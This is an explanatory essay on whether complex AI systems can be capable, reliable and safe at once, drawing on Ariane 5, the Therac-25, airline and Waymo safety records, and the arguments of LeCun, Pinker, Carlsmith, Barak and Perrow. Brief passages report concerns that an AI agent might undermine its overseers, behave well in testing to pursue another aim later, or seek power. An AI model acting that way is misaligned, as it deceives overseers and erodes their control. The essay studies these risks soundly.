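# Can engineers make complex AI systems capable, reliable and safe at once?

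## What capability, reliability and safety mean, and how they come apart

Engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether a complex AI system can be capable, reliable and safe at once. Some believe that the people able to build very powerful AI will also be able to make it reliable and safe, as the builders of airliners did with aircraft. Sceptics point to the long record of unforeseen accidents in complex systems, the limits of testing before use, or the differences between AI and earlier machines. Both sides take much of their vocabulary from system safety. This discipline arose in aviation and aerospace in the 1950s, when engineered systems became too complex for older safety methods (Dobbe, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

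### The basic terms

Capability is what a system can do at its best, and AI developers usually measure it as a success rate on a set of tasks. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied accidents involving software since the 1980s, defines reliability in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) as the probability that something meets its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. Engineers often express reliability as a mean time between failures. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the probability of running for a time t without one is e^(−t/m), where m is that mean. A machine with a mean of 1,000 hours therefore has only a 37 per cent chance of running for its first 1,000 hours without failing.

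Reliability is always judged against a specification, which states what a system must and must not do. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they worked as specified, but they were not designed to stop the car in so short a distance. She adds that if nobody has specified or even assumed any requirements, the system cannot fail, because any behaviour is acceptable.

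A single score can hide the difference between an AI system's capability and its reliability. Suppose that two AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools such as browsers, code and databases) each complete 80 tasks out of 100. One completes the same 80 on every run, so its owner knows which tasks to give it. The other completes a different 80 each time, so its owner can't tell in advance whether it will complete a given task. Researchers at Princeton have tried to measure this difference directly.

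Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions differ from those it was built or tested for. Summer tyres may grip dependably on warm tarmac for years but slide on the first snow, which makes them reliable but not robust. The change from tarmac to snow is an example of distribution shift, a systematic difference between test conditions and conditions of use. A reliability figure applies only to the conditions stated with it.

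Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and engineers have to judge it for the whole system in use, including its operators and the place where it runs. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. These include lost equipment, missions, money and information as well as deaths and injuries. Other definitions are narrower. Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441*, course notes on Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, limits the relevant harms to human injury or death and damage to the system's environment.

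Alignment, a term specific to AI, is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still do harm if those intentions are malicious or mistaken. A system with no means of doing damage may be harmless even if it is misaligned. A 2026 essay on loss of control over AI, named after Leveson's book, describes how an AI agent could undermine the companies and regulators that oversee it, either because someone directed it to or because it was pursuing a misaligned objective.

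A system can do what its makers asked and still cause harm. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a model for allocating care to high-risk patients that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for the severity of illness. Because of structural inequalities in the United States, Black patients spend far less on healthcare for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Verification, which checks a model against its specification, would not have exposed the problem, because the specification itself was wrong. Validation, which checks whether the builders have built the right system, is meant to find such errors. Kroll and colleagues class good benchmark scores, alignment and robustness to altered inputs as properties of a component, which are necessary for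 responsible design but not enough to establish that the system around the component is safe.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

A machine can be reliable but unsafe. A circular saw without a guard may start at every press of the trigger for twenty years, yet it can easily cut the user's hand. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that manufactures its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. A machine can also be safe but unreliable. A lift that stops and clamps its brakes whenever a sensor gives an odd reading may strand its passengers twice a month without injuring any of them. Engineers call this fail-safe design, in which a fault puts the machine into a harmless state.

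Reliability and safety are also measured on different scales. *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, a 2016 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, compares two imaginary programs. One meets its specification in 99 runs out of 100 but kills an average of 0.2 people per run. The other meets its specification in only 80 runs out of 100 but never harms anyone. However much the first program's 99 per cent improved, a buyer could not work out from it how many people the remaining failures kill.

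Reliability and safety can diverge further in systems with many parts, because parts that each work correctly can combine badly. Leveson cites the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed while descending to Mars. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was expected. The onboard software interpreted these signals as a landing, as its engineers had been told to assume, and shut down the descent engines too early. The legs and software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact. More reliable legs or software would have produced the same crash. Human operators can also contribute to an accident by doing what they were trained to do. Leveson writes that this happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and that in other cases operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures.

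Improving one property sometimes worsens the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. Leveson explains such conflicts by distinguishing requirements, which come from a system's purpose, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of achieving that purpose. For a chemical plant, making chemicals is a requirement and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint. Constraints can also conflict with each other. An automated train's doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but in an emergency they must open wherever the train is.

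Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". According to the course notes on Sommerville's textbook, reliability is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The disagreement is smaller if we specify which function has to be reliable. The lift can carry passengers unreliably and still be safe, but its brakes have to clamp nearly every time. Some machines also have no safe way to stop immediately. An airliner at cruising altitude, for example, has to keep flying to be safe. Leveson's claim therefore holds best for systems that people can stop without causing harm, and whether an AI system is one of them depends on what it controls.

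Engineers could once treat reliability as a fair substitute for safety. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) explains that engineers could test electromechanical machines almost exhaustively and remove most design errors before use, leaving mainly random wear. But software does not wear out, and by Leveson's account, nearly all accidents involving it have come from flawed requirements.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

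On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board established the chain of events from telemetry, simulations and two units recovered from the debris.

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement and passed the data to the main computer that steered the engine nozzles. One was active and the other was on standby. Their hardware and software were identical, and practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that crews could resume a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature. The board presumed that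 the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A variable related to that velocity became too large for the alignment software to convert from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had earlier identified seven variables at risk of such an error and protected four. They left the others, including this one, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80 per cent and because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The specification required the unit running this software to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit shut down 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The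 active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the nozzles swung to their extreme positions.

The new launcher was more capable, and its designers had also duplicated the units to make it more reliable. Duplication protects against random hardware faults, because a second unit is unlikely to break at the same moment. It gave no protection here because both units ran the same program under the same conditions. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. The software was not robust, since it worked on Ariane 4's trajectory but not on a faster one, and this made the launcher unreliable.

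Whether safety was lost depends on the definition. For Leveson, the destruction of a launcher is an unacceptable loss and therefore an accident. In the narrower sense of avoiding harm to people, safety was largely maintained. The self-destruct system worked as designed, the debris fell on mangrove swamp and savanna, and the board mentions no injuries.

The project had tested the reference units rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would require. But the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested them against it. A later round of simulations covered the complete flight and could have revealed the failure. In 1992, however, the project had decided to replace the real units in those simulations with software models, partly because it considered the units fully qualified already, though that qualification relied on the incomplete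 specification. By Leveson's definition the units hardly failed, because their supplier had followed the specification. The board itself described the loss as the switching-off of two healthy pieces of equipment.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, correspondence and government records.

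The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about a hundred times as strong. A metal target and a filter on a rotating turntable convert this beam to X-rays and weaken it before it reaches the patient. If the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient can receive the beam at full strength. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevented the beam from firing in an unsafe configuration. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

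In March 1986, this led to a radiation overdose at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where the machine had already treated more than 500 patients. Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 textbook *Safeware*, describes how an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the slip and changed it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed that the parameters were verified. When she started the beam, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered far too little radiation, because the intense beam had saturated its sensors. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose he received at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, and he died five months later.

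AECL had improved the machine's capability and convenience. The new machine reached a higher energy than the Therac-20, took up less space, and gave hospitals both kinds of treatment in one unit. But AECL gave up protection that did not depend on the software. The best evidence that this mattered comes from the Therac-20, which contained the same software error that was involved at Tyler but had hardware interlocks that kept the error from injuring anyone. The two machines differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but few cases show more clearly that the same fault can be harmless in one system and lethal in another. As Leveson and Turner put it, safety is a quality of the system in which software is used and not of the software.

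Leveson calls the Therac-25 software highly reliable, since it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and she says that AECL took this for proof of safety. But the machine as a whole was unreliable in small ways. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. These interruptions had been harmless, and operators learned from them to press a key and carry on. The software also contained coding errors, which Leveson and Turner regard as unusual among computer-related accidents. The Therac-25 shows that a long run of successes reveals little about a rare, deadly fault, but the Mars Polar Lander is a clearer example of reliable parts in an unsafe system.

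AECL's checks missed the danger because they left out the software, which now carried most of the responsibility for safety. In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL apparently excluded software errors because it assumed that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the number. It also seems to have done minimal testing of the software in isolation. The eventual repair included a hardware circuit that, according to Leveson and Turner, stopped the beam after a single pulse of unsafe radiation, whatever the cause.

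### Why it matters that AI models are trained

People wrote the software of Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 line by line, and investigators could later find the faulty lines. Developers of today's AI models instead train a network with a very large number of adjustable values. An algorithm repeatedly changes these values so that the outputs score better, first on predicting large amounts of data and later on tasks and conduct that the developers reward. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and researchers can recover them only in part. Engineers therefore have no list of parts with a specification for each, and they usually cannot correct one fault in isolation, since further training may alter behaviour elsewhere. They also cannot tell from good test results which rule produced them, or therefore what the model will do under other conditions. Leveson warned that the most serious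 safety problems arise when nobody understands what the software should or should not do, and Dobbe applies this warning to such models. Kroll and colleagues argue that treating a large model as a single component does not remove the difficulty, because it only combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions into one. They criticise researchers who assume that AI needs a new science of safety. They think the methods of other high-risk industries apply, provided that engineers use them on the whole system of people, organisations and machines.

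### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about whether AI can be capable, reliable and safe may be disagreeing about what is possible, what engineers know how to do, or what companies and governments will do in time. Evidence on one of these questions may do little to settle the others.

To ask whether a system can have all three properties at once, we need to state a level for each, because safety alone is easy to achieve. Leveson remarks that the surest protection against the accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb is not to build the bomb, and an AI system that nobody switches on is safe in the same way. The harder question is whether a system can do a demanding job while keeping failures below a stated rate and harm below a stated limit. A mathematical proof could rule out particular combinations of levels. One working system that met all the stated levels would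 show that its combination is possible.

Whether known engineering methods can make a system capable, reliable and safe at once is a separate question. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that he considered only one remedy, adding backups, and that simpler designs with fewer tight links between parts can usually achieve the same basic goals. They concede that engineers choose complicated, tightly linked designs because these often offer more functionality and efficiency, so the remedy may reduce capability. Leveson's favourite example of success is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that can be checked by observation, measurement or test. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average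 before it created the programme in 1963. Leveson reported in 2017 that it had lost none covered by the programme in the 54 years since. That is a strong record for known methods, but it comes from machines whose parts engineers can specify and inspect one at a time.

A separate question is whether anyone will combine capability, reliability and safety before powerful systems are in wide use. In both accidents, the engineers had the means to prevent the failure and did not use them. AECL already had a method for preventing overdoses, the interlocks on the Therac-20, and the Ariane board judged that it would have been technically feasible to include almost the entire reference system in the simulations. The accidents are therefore weak evidence that safe launchers or radiation machines are impossible, but they do show how safeguards get left out. Commercial pressure can have the same effect.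 Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and Dobbe reports that the US House of Representatives found financial pressure to compete with Airbus among the causes, along with concealment and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Regulation may also arrive late. The 2026 essay on loss of control quotes Leveson's observation that standards can take years to develop and fall behind current practice, and adds that this is especially harmful in a field that moves as fast as AI.

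If developers produce capable, reliable and safe AI in time, then such AI is possible, but its being possible doesn't mean they will produce it in time. Airliners show that one kind of complex machine can combine the three properties, and they give some support to the methods that made them safe, but they don't settle whether AI developers will apply comparable methods before their systems are in general use.

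## The argument that good engineering will deliver all three

Many optimists expect AI to become safe in the way that aircraft and cars did, through the ordinary work of engineers. Their argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous or undependable product is not very useful, so its makers have good reason to improve it before they sell it.
2. Competent engineers test a system before they deploy it.
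3. Engineers correct the faults that appear once people are using the system.
4. They can do all this at least as fast as new capabilities bring new dangers.

If all four premises are true, AI systems should become safer and more reliable as they become more capable. Optimists seldom state the premise about speed, but the conclusion depends on it. If it is false, developers could correct every fault they find and still fall behind.

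### LeCun's turbojets and Pinker's engineers

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he fears advanced AI far less than they do. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compared the fear that a slightly flawed superintelligent system would take over the world as soon as someone switched it on to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people on board and hope it didn't blow up. He said airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, he argued, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

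LeCun called safety a complicated engineering problem that "we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. He proposes hard-wiring certain objectives so that the system cannot produce an output that violates them. He thinks that writing these guardrails is easier than people suppose, because it resembles writing laws. But hard-wiring would enforce a badly specified guardrail as strictly as a sound one. The developers who used healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness were trying to avoid bias and still specified the wrong thing.

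LeCun returned to the subject in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He describes automatic emergency braking as an application of neural networks that saves lives. It is now mandatory in Europe, and he credits it with a 40 per cent reduction in frontal collisions. The 2015 study he cites covers low-speed braking in rear-end crashes, so it supports a narrower claim. He expects future AI systems to work as research assistants, and says "we will still be their boss" even if they are better than people at solving individual problems. He also believes superintelligence will require a few conceptual breakthroughs. If he is right, engineers have time to develop safety methods alongside the new designs, but they have less time if developers can build superintelligence by enlarging today's models.

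The psychologist Steven Pinker relies more on the good sense of engineers. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he discusses stories in which people tell a powerful AI to make paper clips and it turns everything within reach into paper clips. He argues that these stories require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control "without testing how it works", and an AI that can rearrange matter but cannot understand what its makers meant. Pinker regards balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions as parts of intelligence, so a more capable system should be better at both.

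Pinker also argues from history. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99 per cent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He attributes this to governments and engineers who used accident statistics to improve rules and designs, and he expects the same culture of safety to govern AI. His essay's description of AI systems as unable to reason in steps is out of date, but his argument about engineers does not depend on it. The AI researcher Joshua Achiam has made a related case for ordinary safety practice.

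### The safety record of airliners

Aviation is the optimists' best long-run example. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding on commercial flights, counting deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) gives their results:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
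| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk to airline passengers fell by about 7 per cent a year, which halves it every decade. Passengers in the latest period were about 39 times as safe as those in the earliest. Airlines carried far more people over the same half-century, so this is a clear case of engineers making a technology safer as its use grew.

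Barnett credits extensive training, better technology such as collision-avoidance systems, and the work of bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board. His paper measures the trend and does not test these explanations, but its comparison of countries suggests that institutions matter a great deal. In the two safer groups of countries, the risk of death per boarding in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. In the remaining countries it was 36.5 times as high as in the safest group, or roughly 1 in 2.2 million, which is slightly worse than the world average for 1998–2007. Airlines in these countries fly many of the same aircraft models as airlines elsewhere, so much of the gap probably comes from how people maintain, fly and supervise the aircraft.

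This progress was slow, and many people died along the way. In an editor's note to LeCun's interview, TIME pointed out that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but that it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about 100. The record is therefore strong evidence that engineers correct faults after deployment, but weaker evidence that testing finds those faults beforehand, because manufacturers tested their airliners before selling them and crashes still revealed many of the faults that remained.

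### The safety record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are a closer comparison because their software relies partly on trained neural networks. After years of missed forecasts, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

The newest figures come from Waymo's *Safety Impact* data hub, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo compares the crashes it has to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. They also had 93 per cent fewer crashes that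 injured pedestrians.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, and one of its assumptions favours it. It raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the human figure for serious crashes, where its advantage is largest.

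Independent researchers have also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, considered only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) says that injury crashes were 81 per cent rarer. CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds* reports that the comparison covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles between 2021 and 2024.

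The IIHS results varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports crash reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. These percentages are based on few crashes. Of 736 reported crashes involving Waymo vehicles, IIHS judged only 22 per cent likely to be reportable to the police, and just 64 occurred in autonomous mode. The Austin result in particular may be due to chance. Waymo's later figures for that city, over 21 million miles, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

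Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles of its driving in 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction they found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96 per cent and the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85 per cent. Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 per cent rarer than among drivers generally and 90 per cent rarer than among drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles do not explain Waymo's advantage.

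Together, these comparisons make a good case that a trained system can be capable, fairly reliable and safer than the people it replaces. But they apply to a restricted area. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmarks also leave out freeways.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo issued at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, mostly for situations outside routine city driving. In the best case, the company responded the same day. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car approached a flooded stretch of road and slowed down but did not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company restricted all its cars that day and later formally recalled 3,791 of them. An ordinary carmaker would have had to contact thousands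 of owners. But regulators estimated that all the recalled cars had the defect, because they ran the same kind of software. Shared software lets a company correct a whole fleet at once, but it also puts every fault into the whole fleet, as it put one fault into both of Ariane 5's reference units.

Other corrections did not fix the problem. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district had listed 19 violations and counted at least five after the update. A year later, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update had failed. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had released the fix.

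Closed freeway lanes caused similar trouble. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had driven onto closed stretches of freeway at least 13 times by June 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a solution. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the recall documents, says that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo imposed new limits on 6 November, but three days later its cars entered closed lanes three more times. California then barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company halted freeway trips nationwide.

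None of the 11 incidents that autumn caused a collision or an injury, and the recalls do not negate the low crash rates. But the recalls do weaken the premise that engineers correct faults found in use, because correction can take several attempts, especially in conditions the system's builders have not covered well. Another recall concerned software that could recognise a police officer's hand signal but did not reliably keep obeying it once the officer was out of sight. At one intersection, a Waymo car correctly stopped at an officer's signal, but when passing vehicles hid the officer from view, it drove on and hit another vehicle.

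### Conditions that helped both industries

Airliners and driverless taxis both have a narrow task whose success is easy to define, which is to deliver passengers without hurting anyone. Engineers can therefore count failures and compare one year with the next. Barak argues that general AI has no single outcome to measure in this way. People can use it to cause physical harm or spread misinformation, and it may also cause harm on its own or change society too quickly. A developer could reduce one of these dangers while another grew, and no single figure would show whether the overall danger had risen or fallen.

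Engineers in both industries also learned from many failures that society could survive. An air crash may kill hundreds of people, but investigators can study the wreckage. Most failures of driverless cars are far smaller. In 41 per cent of the collisions that Waymo reported to the regulator, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Such collisions hurt almost nobody but give engineers a steady supply of information.

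Much of this information also reaches outsiders. The federal investigators who examine airline accidents are also examining a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. NHTSA's reporting rules allowed IIHS to check the company's claims, although IIHS thinks the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

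Manufacturers in both industries answer to outside authorities, but to different degrees. The FAA certifies an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, so driverless cars face a weaker initial check. But regulators can investigate, and California has shown that it can take driverless cars off its freeways. Liability is a further incentive for safety. After a crash, investigators can usually identify the victim, the vehicle and the company responsible. Since Waymo owns its cars, it cannot easily blame a careless owner.

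A narrow AI product, such as software that looks for tumours in medical scans, could meet most of these conditions, but a general assistant that millions of people use for any purpose would meet fewer. The aviation and driving records therefore support the optimists' argument most strongly for specialised systems.

### Whether customers will demand safety

Even some people who worry about AI support the premise that dangerous products are not useful. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues that if developers could not give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect companies to struggle to sell them, rather than many such robots killing people's cats. He also predicted that driverless cars would probably be quite safe by the time they were in widespread use, and Waymo's record so far is consistent with that prediction.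 Failures can also be expensive. Carlsmith cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

The premise is weaker when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Airline passengers have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous airline, because they could be killed in a crash. A fraudster who uses AI to deceive pensioners has no such reason to avoid a dangerous product, because it is useful to him for the same reason it is dangerous to them. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where emitters benefit from burning fuel while other people bear much of the harm. A developer that releases a risky AI system may similarly profit while the public bears most of the risk. Competition can make this worse, since a company that spends longer on safety may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

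Carlsmith himself gives the optimists a good reply when he notes that pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first and sell products that can kill, but have not abandoned safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability have set a high enough minimum standard. The makers of a sufficiently destructive AI system would also be among its victims, unlike most polluters.

The pharmaceutical example shows that governments can hold companies responsible for harm to others, but not that companies would protect outsiders without such pressure. The premise about useful products therefore depends partly on the law. Self-interest is not a complete safeguard either. Carlsmith points out that any single release may add only a little to the total risk, and that people have often risked death for power, glory or scientific discovery.

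Customers also cannot keep every misbehaving product off the market, because they will reject one that obviously misbehaves but buy one that behaves well throughout testing and misbehaves later. Carlsmith worries most about such systems, because their usefulness makes them hard to resist.

### Whether safety comes with capability

Carlsmith also objects more generally that it is easier to build something that performs a function than something that performs it safely and reliably, because safety takes extra effort. Any plane that flies safely also flies, so the first plane to fly cannot come later than the first to fly safely, and it will usually come earlier. Carlsmith makes the same comparison between email programs and secure email programs, and between nuclear chain reactions and safe reactors.

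This shows which of the two achievements comes first, but not how long the second takes to follow. The optimists' best reply is that developers can wait to release a system. Waymo tested its cars with human safety drivers before it let them carry passengers alone, so the public did not have to ride in the first version that could drive. Safety is also a large part of some capabilities. A car that often crashes drives badly, and any improvement in its driving is likely to prevent some crashes. Barak doubts that AI will become safe by default, but he regards safety as an AI capability that should improve as developers put more resources into it.

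Carlsmith gives three reasons why the gap may be unusually wide for advanced AI. Developers understand trained models far less well than engineers understand bridges and planes. An advanced AI system might also behave well during a test because passing would help it pursue a different aim later, which a plane cannot do. Finally, some failures could spread and become harder to stop, as an escaped virus does, leaving much less room for trial and error.

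Optimists have answers to at least the first two. Barak thinks full understanding is unnecessary, because people already control corporations and complex software through specifications, regulations and contracts. Deceptive behaviour seems less likely if Pinker is right that intelligent systems will grasp what their makers intend. Carlsmith agrees that advanced systems will probably understand what people want, but replies that they might not pursue it. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and cites orangutans as intelligent animals without one. Carlsmith's concern is that systems might seek power even without such a desire, because power is useful for almost any goal. But he concedes that training may select strongly against visible attempts to gain power, and that his abstractions could mislead in this part of his argument.

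Pinker's argument shows only that greater capability can remove one cause of accidents, misunderstood instructions. A more capable system should misunderstand fewer instructions, but whether it acts on what it understands depends on how its developers trained it.

### Whether institutions can keep up

Barak accepts much of the optimistic case. He agrees that people will spend more on safety as AI takes on more important work, and that AI agents will need to be safe to be useful. But he objects that the technical work takes time, and that markets and other institutions take time to adapt. Aviation had 50 years to do this, while AI, he writes, might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade.

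The speed matters because total harm can grow even as each use becomes safer. Suppose that the risk per use of a technology halves every ten years, as it did for airline passengers, while the number of uses doubles every year. After ten years each use is half as risky, but there are 1,024 times as many uses, so the total harm is 512 times as great. Driverless taxis partly avoid this problem because they replace human drivers, who crash more often. An AI system that does something entirely new may not replace anything comparably dangerous.

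Optimists can reply that software improves much faster than aircraft. Waymo changed its whole fleet on the day of the flood incident, while an airline may need months to modify its planes. Evidence also accumulates faster. Waymo's researchers based their 2024 comparison on 7.1 million miles, and by June 2026 the company had 271.3 million. Pinker would add that advanced societies already have a culture of safety and don't need to invent one for AI. Institutions may also have longer to prepare than Barak expects if LeCun is right that superintelligence still needs conceptual breakthroughs.

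Waymo's history supports both sides. The company can send out new software within hours, but finding out whether it has solved a problem takes much longer. NHTSA began investigating the school-bus violations in October 2025 and was still trying to find out in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Use of the service had grown before such questions were settled, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek. Waymo's cars perform a narrow task, their regulator is experienced, and cameras could record the violations. Regulators would have a harder job with an AI system that had more varied uses.

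Barak proposes that developers devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and protective measures, so that this work grows with their systems. Optimists could accept this and keep their argument, since the proposal would supply computing power for the testing and correction they expect engineers to do.

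## Whether serious accidents in complex systems are inevitable

Optimists expect engineers to find faults through testing and use, and correct them. Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people do this work. He reached this view while writing a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and developed it in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He used "normal accident" to mean one that arises from a system's structure, through an interaction of failures that nobody foresaw. He didn't mean that such accidents are frequent.

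### Perrow's argument

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* (2001) starts from the premise that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. The design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail, so engineers add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with most single failures.

He then argues that in some systems, small failures can combine in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators do not understand at the time. He calls this property interactive complexity. An assembly line lacks it, because a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another has more of it, because a fault can spread between processes that are otherwise largely unrelated. A large plant has too many possible combinations for engineers to check each one or train operators to recognise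 it. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and 2,000 valves can form about 2 million pairs and 665 billion sets of four, nearly all of them harmless.

Some complex systems are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes the next and leaves people little slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failure may be impossible to stop but is usually easy to understand. Perrow expects normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, which he thinks include nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and weapon systems.

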